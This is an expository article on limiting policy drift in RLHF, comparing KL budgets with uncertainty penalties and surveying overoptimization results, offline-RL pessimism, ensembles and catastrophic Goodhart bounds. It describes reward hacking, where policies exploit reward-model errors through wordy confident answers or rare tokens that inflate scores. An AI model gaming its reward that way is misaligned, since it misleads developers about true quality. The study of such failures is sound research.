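# Penalizing uncertain reward as a limit on how far a trained policy drifts

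## Reward models, policy drift and the idea of a limit that adapts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements of quality that nobody can write down as a rule. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They ask people to compare pairs of responses, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will choose. Then they adjust the first model until the reward model scores its responses highly. The model being adjusted is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy is the model before this adjustment.

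People have checked the reward model on only a small part of what a policy can produce, and training can move the policy outside that part. Developers usually respond by capping how far the policy may move. Penalizing uncertain reward limits drift differently, by lowering the score where the reward model has little evidence, so the policy can move further where evidence is plentiful.

### Learning a score from comparisons

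*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a current source. The comparison records which response the person preferred, but not how strongly or why.

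The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such records into scores. It gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and it makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two numbers:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If one response scores a point higher, the model predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the dataset. This loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and large when it scores well below. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding the same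 constant to every score changes no prediction, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that converts its last internal state into a single number.

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to score responses the policy generates, then update the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. The standard algorithm for these updates is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Best-of-n sampling, a cruder alternative, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters.

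### Overoptimization

The reward model only approximates the true reward, the quality it is meant to predict. Early in training, the reward model's score and the true reward usually rise together. Later the score keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning a high score even on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted. His examples of overoptimization include wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

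Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements required, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

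They measured movement by KL divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π is the policy and π₀ the reference policy. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n the value has a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 responses costs about 5.9 nats. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with two curves:

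- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the paper) depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More data helped too, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

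*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The original experiment leaves out the gap between labels and human intent, because it defines the true reward as the gold model's output.

### The KL budget

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 restrain the policy with a penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy. The objective is to maximize

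E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the weight β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by an exponential of the score divided by β. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, that one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. The factor is the same even if the extra point was a mistake by the reward model, and whether the score rests on ten thousand similar comparisons or on none. An uncertainty penalty is meant to make the policy take that difference in evidence into account.

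Developers can instead fix a cap K and maximize the score subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that for a suitable weight the penalized problem is the Lagrangian form of the capped one. Each β gives an optimal policy at some distance from the reference policy, and a larger β gives a closer one. So for any cap that binds, some β gives the same policy, and "KL budget" can refer to either the penalty or the cap. The match holds for only one reward model at a time, because doubling all its scores lets the policy move further under the same β but not under the same cap.

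Stopping training early seems to have much the same effect as a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight in their reinforcement learning runs, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence that the policy had reached. Changing the weight moved the policy along the curve of gold score against KL divergence but didn't shift the curve itself, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. This provides a demanding test for any rival limit. If it follows the evidence better, it should give more true reward at the same KL divergence.

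### The validated region

The KL term penalizes distance from the reference policy, and its main purpose is usually said to be keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) both give this explanation. In the standard set-up, people label responses that the reference policy generated, so a policy that stays close to it also stays close to the labelled data.

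The validated region is the set of prompts and responses on which the reward model has been checked against human judgement, plus those similar enough for its accuracy to carry over. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) represents the core of this region as the distribution of labelled prompts paired with responses drawn from the reference policy. The edge is harder to specify because "similar enough" depends on how the reward model generalizes, which nobody can determine from the dataset alone.

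Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried to identify which responses fall within the range of the preference data. They modelled which next tokens occur in that data and called a response supported if all its tokens were in that set. They paired responses generated during training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the reward model preferred the same response as a gold model. The two models agreed on 75.91% of the supported pairs and 58.10% of the unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

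KL divergence is a poor measure of whether a policy has left this region, and it errs in both directions. Suppose the reference policy opens one answer in a thousand with a particular harmless greeting, and the new policy opens every answer with it but is otherwise identical. The KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than picking the best of 1,000 responses produces. A tight cap would rule out this change although the answers are as good as before. Now suppose that on one prompt in a hundred the policy switches entirely to a response to which the reference policy gave a probability of one in a billion. The divergence is 20.7 nats on those prompts but 0.2 nats on average, so a cap of 1 nat on the average would allow the change, even though a response that rare is very unlikely to resemble anything people have labelled. Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes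 to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while tiny, well-aimed changes can alter its behaviour a great deal and add little KL divergence.

The reference policy may also fall outside the validated region. If the labelled responses came from other models, as in the PRISM example, a policy can have zero KL divergence from it and still write responses the reward model has never been checked on.

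Ackermann and colleagues tested for the first kind of error, in which the limit forbids an improvement. They trained a small model to summarize posts, then reset the reference policy for KL divergence from the original policy to the current one and continued training with the same reward model. The share of summaries that a gold model rated above the dataset's own rose from 59.6% to 67.5%, so the original budget had been blocking real gains. But resetting the reference policy also loosens the limit, and lowering β improved the ordinary method too. The result, which comes from a single random seed, is therefore better evidence that the budget was too small than that it had the wrong shape.

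Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the right drift budget depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the cap on drift. Past a K of roughly log M, further drift adds no gain and risks overoptimization. Their experiments ran from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and under their bounds that 500-fold increase justifies raising the cap by only about 3 to 6 nats. The square root of log M fitted the peak gold scores very well (R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model), although plain log M did nearly as well at 0.990. One dataset may hold thousands of comparisons about recipes and a dozen about tax law, so a single K chosen for the total will be too tight for the recipes or too loose for the tax law.

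### Two kinds of uncertainty

A limit that follows the evidence needs a measure of how much evidence there is, and here it's easy to measure the wrong thing.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. For example, a reward model trained on short English summaries might have to score a long legal memo in Portuguese. People might agree perfectly about the memo's quality, but the model has no basis for predicting their verdict without labels on similar memos. It also matters which responses are labeled. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model too simple to represent human preferences exactly will learn the best fit for the responses it was trained on, and even unlimited data from the reference policy won't make that the best fit for a policy that has drifted away from it.

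Disagreement among labelers is different because collecting more labels doesn't remove it. If you ask a thousand people whether a brisk answer or a thorough one is better, they may split evenly, and asking another thousand will only measure the split more precisely. Such disagreement is common. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%.

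The Bradley–Terry formula does not separate human disagreement from epistemic uncertainty. A predicted probability of 50% can mean that the reward model was trained on many close comparisons of this kind, or that it was trained on nothing relevant and happens to give equal scores. Epistemic uncertainty can even be low where disagreement is high. In the linear version of the model that Liu and colleagues analyse, a comparison contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a win, so collecting evenly split comparisons reduces epistemic uncertainty fastest. A penalty on human disagreement would steer the policy away from matters of taste, on which the reward model may be accurate.

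### The proposal and its four premises

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, state the remedy in a line: where the reward model is uncertain, assign a lower reward. The name for this is pessimism, and it comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed log of past decisions. In symbols, training replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y) − u(x, y), where u is the uncertainty penalty. Coste and colleagues, for instance, trained several reward models and based u on the spread of their scores. The best policy becomes

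π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − u(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

and a response with a penalty of u loses a factor of exp(u/β) in weight. Suppose one response scores 2 with no penalty and another scores 3 with a penalty of 2. The policy now favours the first.

This tightens the limit where evidence is thin, but it doesn't by itself give the policy more freedom where evidence is plentiful. If a developer adds u and keeps the old cap on KL divergence, the policy can go no further than before in any direction. To allow more freedom, the developer must also raise that cap and rely on u to limit some of the drift. Whether that reliance is justified depends on a chain of four premises.

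1. The reward model's errors are larger outside the validated region. Overestimates are the dangerous ones, since training seeks out high scores. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from its data that longer answers are better and applies the rule at lengths where it no longer holds. They think that failures of this kind cause most of the fall in true reward, though this is their interpretation of the curves and they didn't measure it separately. The accuracy figures from Dai and colleagues are more direct support.

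2. The uncertainty estimate rises there. An ordinary reward model outputs one number and no error bar, so the estimate has to come from some added machinery, and Hahami and colleagues make its usefulness conditional on its tracking true epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble fails this condition if its members all make the same mistake, because they then agree.

3. The penalty is large enough to offset the error. If the reward model overrates a response by 3 points and u is 0.3, nine-tenths of the incentive to produce that response survives, however well u picks out the right places. Developers can multiply u by a constant, but the right constant depends on the size of errors that they can't see.

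4. Improvements that are real are not penalized as heavily. Only differences between scores count, so if every response to a prompt gets the same penalty, it cancels out in Z(x) and the policy doesn't change. The penalty has to discriminate. That is hard, because a better way of answering is often also an unfamiliar one, and it may look as uncertain to the reward model as an exploit does. Dai and colleagues object to existing uncertainty penalties on a related ground: they also lower the scores of responses inside the region where the reward model is sound, which can leave the policy short of the best response available there. And if u rises only because a response is improbable under the reference policy, it adds no information that the KL budget didn't already contain.

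## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers first worked out the case for pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed record and can't try anything new. The record might hold medical treatments or human driving, where trial and error would be dangerous. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes conservatism, or pessimism, as the field's dominant design principle, and traces it to the aim of deploying the learned policy unchanged. RLHF is similar because, although the policy writes new responses throughout training, in the standard set-up nobody labels them, so the stock of human judgements stays fixed.

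### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the problem with a multi-armed bandit, a task in which the agent chooses one of several actions and receives a noisy reward. Suppose 200 actions each have an average reward of zero, with noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset contains 100 trials of each of the first 100 actions and one trial of each of the rest. The highest observed average will be about 0.25 in the first group and about 2.5 in the second. An agent that picks the action with the highest observed average will almost always pick one that was tried only once, with an estimated reward of about 2.5 and a true average of zero.

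Each of the 200 averages is unbiased, but choosing the largest introduces bias because the choice and the errors depend on the same data. Jin and colleagues call this dependence a spurious correlation.

An agent that can experiment soon discovers mistakes in its estimates, so online algorithms often add a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that offline, where the agent cannot experiment, the same bonus steers it towards actions on which it has no data. The remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty instead.

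### The guarantee for a single decision

Let r*(x, y) be the true reward of action y in situation x, r(x, y) the estimate, and u(x, y) the penalty. Suppose that the penalty is at least as large as the error everywhere: |r(x, y) − r*(x, y)| ≤ u(x, y) for every x and y. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes the average of r − u, let π* be the best policy, and write E_π for an average over the actions that π takes. Then:

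1. E_π̂[r*] ≥ E_π̂[r − u], because the estimate overshoots by at most u.
2. E_π̂[r − u] ≥ E_π*[r − u], because π̂ maximizes this quantity.
3. E_π*[r − u] ≥ E_π*[r* − 2u], because the estimate undershoots by at most u.

Joining the three gives

E_π*[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ 2 · E_π*[u]

So the chosen policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the average penalty on the best policy's choices. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove the single-action version in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and call it folklore.

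The penalty on actions that π* never takes doesn't appear in the bound. A bad action with almost no data may have a greatly overestimated reward, but by assumption its penalty is at least as large as the overestimate, so the error alone can't make it rank above a good action. Without the penalty, the same argument gives a bound of E_π*[u] + E_π̂[u]. The extra term, E_π̂[u], is the uncertainty on the actions the optimizer picks, and the optimizer favors overestimated actions. To keep that term small, the data would have to cover every action that might look attractive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the improvement from adding the penalty as a move from all-policy coverage to single-policy coverage.

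*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a formula for the penalty when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The penalty is √(log(2k/δ) / (2N)), where k is the number of actions, N is the number of trials of the action being penalized, and δ is the permitted failure probability. Suppose there are two actions and δ is 0.1. Action A averaged 0.60 over 400 trials and action B averaged 0.80 over four. The penalties are 0.07 for A and 0.68 for B, so A has the higher penalized average, 0.53 compared with 0.12. If A is the better action, the guarantee limits the loss to 0.14. If B is better, the limit is 1.36, which is uninformative because two rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

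The proof doesn't rely on π* being the best policy, so the bound holds against any policy. When the data don't cover the best policy, π̂ still does nearly as well as the best one they do cover.

The argument depends entirely on the assumption about u. Overestimates must stay within u everywhere, because nobody knows beforehand which policy the optimizer will find, but underestimates matter only on actions that π* takes.

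### Several decisions in a row

In many offline problems, the agent makes a sequence of H decisions, each of which changes the state it faces next. Errors in the estimated value of a state therefore spread to earlier steps. If the agent overrates a state at step five, it also overrates every action at step four that leads there.

Jin and colleagues handle this with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates, for every state and action, the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows. It subtracts a penalty, clips the result to the range of possible rewards, and picks the action with the highest remaining value. That value feeds into the calculation for the step before. If the penalty at every step covers the error of that step's estimate, with high probability and for all states and actions at once, then

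loss ≤ 2 · E_π*[u₁ + u₂ + … + u_H]

This is the one-step bound summed along the path that the best policy would follow.

Jin and colleagues also derive the penalty for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in d features. The penalty is a constant times √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is the feature vector of a state and action, and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded data plus the identity matrix. It is small when the data contain many cases whose features point in the same direction as φ, even if that exact state and action never occurred. When the data cover the best policy's path, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for K recorded runs. They prove that in the worst case no algorithm can improve on the general bound for linear problems, except by factors that depend on d and the horizon H.

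### MOPO: penalizing an uncertain simulator

In robotics the penalty can't come from such a formula, because the models are neural networks. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) first trains several networks on the recorded data. Each one takes a state and an action and predicts a normal distribution over the next state and the reward. The algorithm then uses these networks to simulate a few steps of the current policy from recorded states, and trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated experience. In the simulated steps it replaces the reward r with r − λu, where u is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts.

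The supporting theorem has the same form as the guarantee above. If u bounds the distance between predicted and true transitions, the penalized return never exceeds the true return, and the learned policy does at least as well as any other policy minus twice that policy's own penalties. But the u used in the experiments is not guaranteed to bound this distance, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and they tune λ by hand. It is also an odd measure of ignorance, because each network's predicted standard deviation estimates how noisy the outcome is, and several networks can all predict little noise while predicting different outcomes.

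Two experiments bear directly on whether an uncertainty penalty gives a policy more useful freedom than a limit on divergence. One used recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run, rescored to reward jumping. The other used recordings of a four-legged "ant", rescored to reward running at a 30-degree angle. In both, the policy had to depart from the behavior in the data to do well. The experiments included a comparison with BRAC, a family of methods that penalize divergence from the policy that produced the data.

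| | Best recorded run | Simulator, no penalty | MOPO | Better BRAC variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, jumping | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 | 1,070 |
| Ant, at an angle | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 | 2,333 |

MOPO beat BRAC, which uses a divergence penalty, on both tasks, though only narrowly on the ant task. Part of its margin on the jumping task came from the simulator, since a policy trained there without the uncertainty penalty still scored nearly three times as much as BRAC. The ant result is better evidence for the uncertainty penalty, because without it the policy learned almost nothing.

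MOPO's results were mixed on D4RL, a standard benchmark of recorded data for simulated robots. It had the best scores on all three datasets that recorded a policy throughout its training. On recordings of a single half-trained walking robot, it scored 18 and BRAC scored 81, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in such data are too uniform for the simulator to generalize from. On one dataset that mixed expert and mediocre runs of a hopping robot, the penalty hurt performance. MOPO scored 24, while a policy trained in the simulator without the penalty scored 56.

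### Conservative Q-learning: lowering values without measuring uncertainty

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating uncertainty altogether. They train a Q-function, a network that predicts the total future reward of taking an action in a state. Ordinary training fits this prediction to the recorded reward plus the predicted value of what follows. Their method adds a term to the loss:

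α · (average Q over actions the network currently rates highly − average Q over actions in the data)

Minimizing this term lowers the values of highly rated actions and raises the values of recorded ones. These effects roughly cancel for highly rated actions that appear in the data, while the values of those missing from the data only go down. The policy then trains on these values as usual. If α is large enough, the policy's predicted value is a lower bound on its true value, and the α required falls as data accumulate.

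Kumar and colleagues show that in the simplest case this amounts to charging the policy, in each state, for

Σ π(a|s) · (π(a|s) / π_b(a|s) − 1)

where π_b is the policy that produced the data. Statisticians know this sum as the chi-squared divergence. So conservative Q-learning, though usually filed under pessimism, is in this respect closer to a KL budget than to an uncertainty penalty. It charges for taking an action more often than the data did. At a given α, an action that makes up 1% of the data costs the same whether the record holds ten examples of it or ten thousand.

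Chi-squared divergence treats rare actions differently from KL divergence. Switching to a one-in-a-billion response on one prompt in a hundred adds only 0.2 nats of KL divergence, but gives an average chi-squared divergence of about ten million. The harmless greeting has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 999. A chi-squared penalty is therefore very large for the dangerous change, but it is also much larger than a KL penalty for the harmless one.

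With 1% of the available data for the Atari game Q*bert, the method scored about 14,000, while the best earlier method scored 384. Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted with actual returns on three hopping-robot datasets. Their method underestimated returns by 7 to 43 points, whereas training 20 Q-functions and taking the lowest prediction overestimated them by 2,470 to 885,000.

### Is pessimism actually optimal?

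Xiao and colleagues argue that the theory behind pessimism proves less than it seems to. They consider one choice among k actions, where action i has nᵢ recorded trials, and a family of rules that pick the action with the highest value of

average reward + α/√nᵢ

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, a positive α an optimistic one, and zero the greedy rule of choosing the action with the highest average. Every rule in the family, with α in a suitable range, provably has the best possible worst-case loss up to a logarithmic factor. Worst-case loss doesn't distinguish between the rules because each does badly on some problems. The pessimistic rule can miss the best action if it has the fewest trials, and the optimistic rule can choose the action with the fewest trials when it is a poor one.

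No rule is best on every problem. Optimism does better when the data cover all the bad actions thoroughly and the good ones poorly, while pessimism does better when at least one good action is well covered. For any rule that is sound in the worst case, Xiao and colleagues construct a problem on which another such rule does better by an arbitrarily large factor.

They defend pessimism by changing the criterion. One measure of a problem's difficulty is how accurately anyone could estimate the value of the best action from the data if told which action it was. When the loss is divided by this difficulty, the ratio for the pessimistic rule stays within a slowly growing logarithmic factor on every problem, while the ratios for the greedy and optimistic rules can grow without limit. Pessimism therefore does well whenever the data are informative about the best action. It also has a better bound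 than optimism in at least 251 of the 252 possible cases when a random half of ten actions is well covered. In their simulations, pessimism was the best of the three rules on a growing share of problems as the number of actions rose.

Pessimism therefore assumes that the recorded data contains something good. This seems reasonable for a language model, because the reference policy is already competent and there are a huge number of bad, unlabelled responses. It seems less reasonable when the aim is a kind of answer much better than any in the comparisons.

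### Ensembles and the independence of their members

An ensemble of 20 Q-functions failed in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, but An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, found that using the lowest of N predictions works if N is large enough. When predictions follow a normal distribution, taking the minimum is like subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from the mean. The multiple is roughly 0.6 for two members, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500. With enough members, this rule beat conservative Q-learning by a wide margin on the datasets they tried first, but one hopping-robot dataset required 500 members.

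The reason is that members of the ensemble can share the same errors. An and colleagues looked at how each member's prediction changes as the action moves away from a recorded one, and found that performance fell when these slopes lined up. If all the members' predictions rise in the same direction, they agree about actions in that direction, and the penalty there is close to zero however wrong they are. An and colleagues therefore added a training term that pushes the slopes apart, which cut the number of members needed to about a tenth.

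The drawback of that fix is that the term creates disagreement in every direction around the recorded actions, whether or not there is any reason for the ensemble members to differ. An and colleagues wanted to let the policy take unfamiliar actions whose values the ensemble can predict confidently, but forced disagreement partly turns the penalty back into one for leaving the data.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found another way for ensemble members to lose their independence. Most ensemble methods, including that of An and colleagues, train every member towards one shared target, which already contains the pessimistic value of the next state. The network's generalization then carries the uncertainty penalty from state to state, and can give some states a negative weight, which turns the penalty into a bonus. In 221 of 1,000 random toy problems, the shared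 target made the estimate optimistic for at least one action. This can't happen if each member learns from its own predictions and the algorithm measures the spread only at the end, because a standard deviation is never negative.

The versions with shared and separate targets differ by two lines of code. Shared targets failed completely on tasks where a simulated ant must find its way through a maze. With separate targets and 64 ensemble members, the ant scored 73 and 71 on the two hardest datasets, against 40 and 48 for the best earlier method. Ensembles that use less compute by sharing most of the network among their members failed on these mazes under most settings.

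The two papers report conflicting results on ensemble size, and neither resolves the conflict. An and colleagues improved results by adding members under a shared minimum target, but Ghasemipour and colleagues saw performance drop on 7 of 12 datasets when they went from 4 members to 64 with the same kind of target.

The members were also only partly independent, since they had the same architecture and data and differed only in their random starting weights. Separate targets keep one member's estimates from affecting another's, but misleading data will still mislead every member. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that when the data contained only expert actions, disagreement among the members could be an inadequate guide, and they had to add a term like the one in conservative Q-learning to keep the policy near the data.

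### What changes for language models

A language model's task is a single decision. The prompt is the situation, the whole response is the action, and the reward arrives once. One can treat each token as a step, but the next state is just the text so far plus that token, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Having only one decision avoids much of the difficulty of multi-step problems. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that valid bounds over many steps are hard to obtain because each one builds on earlier bounds, and that the standard correction makes them far too cautious. The problem of shared targets also disappears, because reward models learn from human labels and not from their own predictions.

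In language model training, the probability of any response under the reference policy can be computed exactly, so a KL budget is exact and takes little compute. In robotics, the data often come from an unknown mixture of people and programs, and methods that limit divergence must first estimate what that mixture would have done. An et al. and Kumar et al. both cite this as a drawback of such methods. An uncertainty penalty therefore has to improve on a stronger alternative in language models than it did in robotics.

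Keeping a policy close to its reference can still cause problems later in training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model directly on preferences with three strengths of penalty for leaving the reference policy, then continued training against an ensemble of three small reward models. The stronger the original penalty, the more the model later gained reward without getting better at mathematics problems. Three settings would fall in that order by chance one time in six, so this is only tentative evidence of a risk. The study also varied a penalty on divergence, not one on uncertainty.

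The largest change in RLHF is that the outcome of an action is known and the reward is estimated, whereas MOPO penalizes uncertainty about the outcome. Counting trials is useless because almost no response occurs twice, so u has to be based on similarity, as in the linear penalty of Jin and colleagues. Their theory also assumes that the recorded rewards come from the same process that will later judge the policy, which may not be true of human comparisons. If labellers consistently prefer longer answers that are no better, more labels will shrink the penalty without reducing the error, and the inequality that the guarantee depends on will fail.

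## What a KL budget and an uncertainty penalty each guarantee

Human comparisons show how accurate a reward model is on responses from the reference policy. A trained policy writes different responses, so developers need a reason to think the accuracy carries over. A KL budget relies on how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference policy, while an uncertainty penalty relies on knowing how wrong the score could be for each response.

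### How accuracy carries over

Write e(x, y) = r(x, y) − r*(x, y) for the reward model's error, and ε for the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, √E_π₀[e²]. Three steps turn ε into a limit on the trained policy's average error:

1. An average over π equals an average over π₀ in which each response has the weight w = π/π₀. So E_π[|e|] = E_π₀[w · |e|].
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E_π₀[w · |e|] ≤ √E_π₀[w²] · ε.
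3. E_π₀[w²] equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀.

Together they give

E_π[|e|] ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²)

Statisticians call this argument a change of measure. If ε is 0.5 and the chi-squared divergence is 3, the policy's average error is at most 1. For the policy that opens every answer with a rare but harmless greeting, the divergence is 999 and the limit on average error is 15.8, although its answers are as good as before.

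The bound uses one number from the reward model and one from the policy, so it doesn't depend on which responses the policy has moved towards. Suppose two policies each double the probability of a tenth of the reference policy's output. One favors responses that resemble thousands of labelled examples, and the other favors responses that resemble none. They have the same chi-squared divergence and therefore the same bound. If an uncertainty penalty u is at least as large as the error on every response, the bound becomes E_π[u], which is much lower for the first policy than for the second.

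Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to guarantee an improvement in true reward. They require only that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation, ρ, on the reference policy's own behavior. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in score − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²) / ρ

If ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 4, a policy whose score has risen by 2 standard deviations has gained at least 1 standard deviation of true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sets the matching penalty weight to the score's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so the penalty is weaker when the reward model is better. Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in four realistic environments, including RLHF, and found that the chi-squared penalties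 tended to be less sensitive to the choice of weight and often led to higher true reward. But ρ, like ε, is a single number for the whole distribution.

### KL divergence and extreme errors

KL divergence gives a weaker bound. No policy can raise the KL-penalized objective above β · log Z, the value that the exact solution reaches. Putting the error in place of the score gives, for every policy and every β above zero,

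E_π[e] ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · log E_π₀[exp(e/β)]

The last term averages exponentials, so rare, very large errors dominate it. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the best choice of β limits the average error to σ · √(2 · KL). With σ = 0.5 and a KL divergence of 8 nats, that limit is 2. If very large errors are common enough, the last term is infinite and there is no bound.

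Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit fails when the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Their construction takes the responses that score above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. As t grows, the KL divergence falls towards zero, but the average score still rises by at least about c.

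For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. To gain at least 10 points from responses scoring above a threshold of 1,000, the policy has to produce these one-in-a-billion responses 1% of the time, which uses 0.15 nats of KL divergence. With a threshold of a million, the same gain uses 0.0003 nats. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, the gain would use about 10 nats however high the threshold. In the heavy-tailed 1/t³ case, chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 at the lower threshold to 100 million at the higher one.

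If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero has almost the same true reward as the reference policy. The score can therefore grow without limit while the true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They don't claim that training would find such a policy, and no such policy can exist if the reward has an upper limit.

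They also prove that lowering β raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent, both are light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were close to a normal distribution, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could exploit while keeping its KL divergence small. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

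This is decent evidence against the extreme failure in those two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. The search also measured scores, while the theorems are about errors, which nobody can observe without the true reward.

Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization reduce true reward at moderate KL divergence, which shouldn't happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, and they show that it isn't enough to assume instead that errors average zero at every level of quality. For example, a reward model could make large random errors, averaging zero, on responses of middling quality and no errors on the best and worst. Nearly all the responses above a very high score would then be middling ones overscored by chance, and raising the threshold further wouldn't bring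 in the best ones.

### Loss and the exponential of the error

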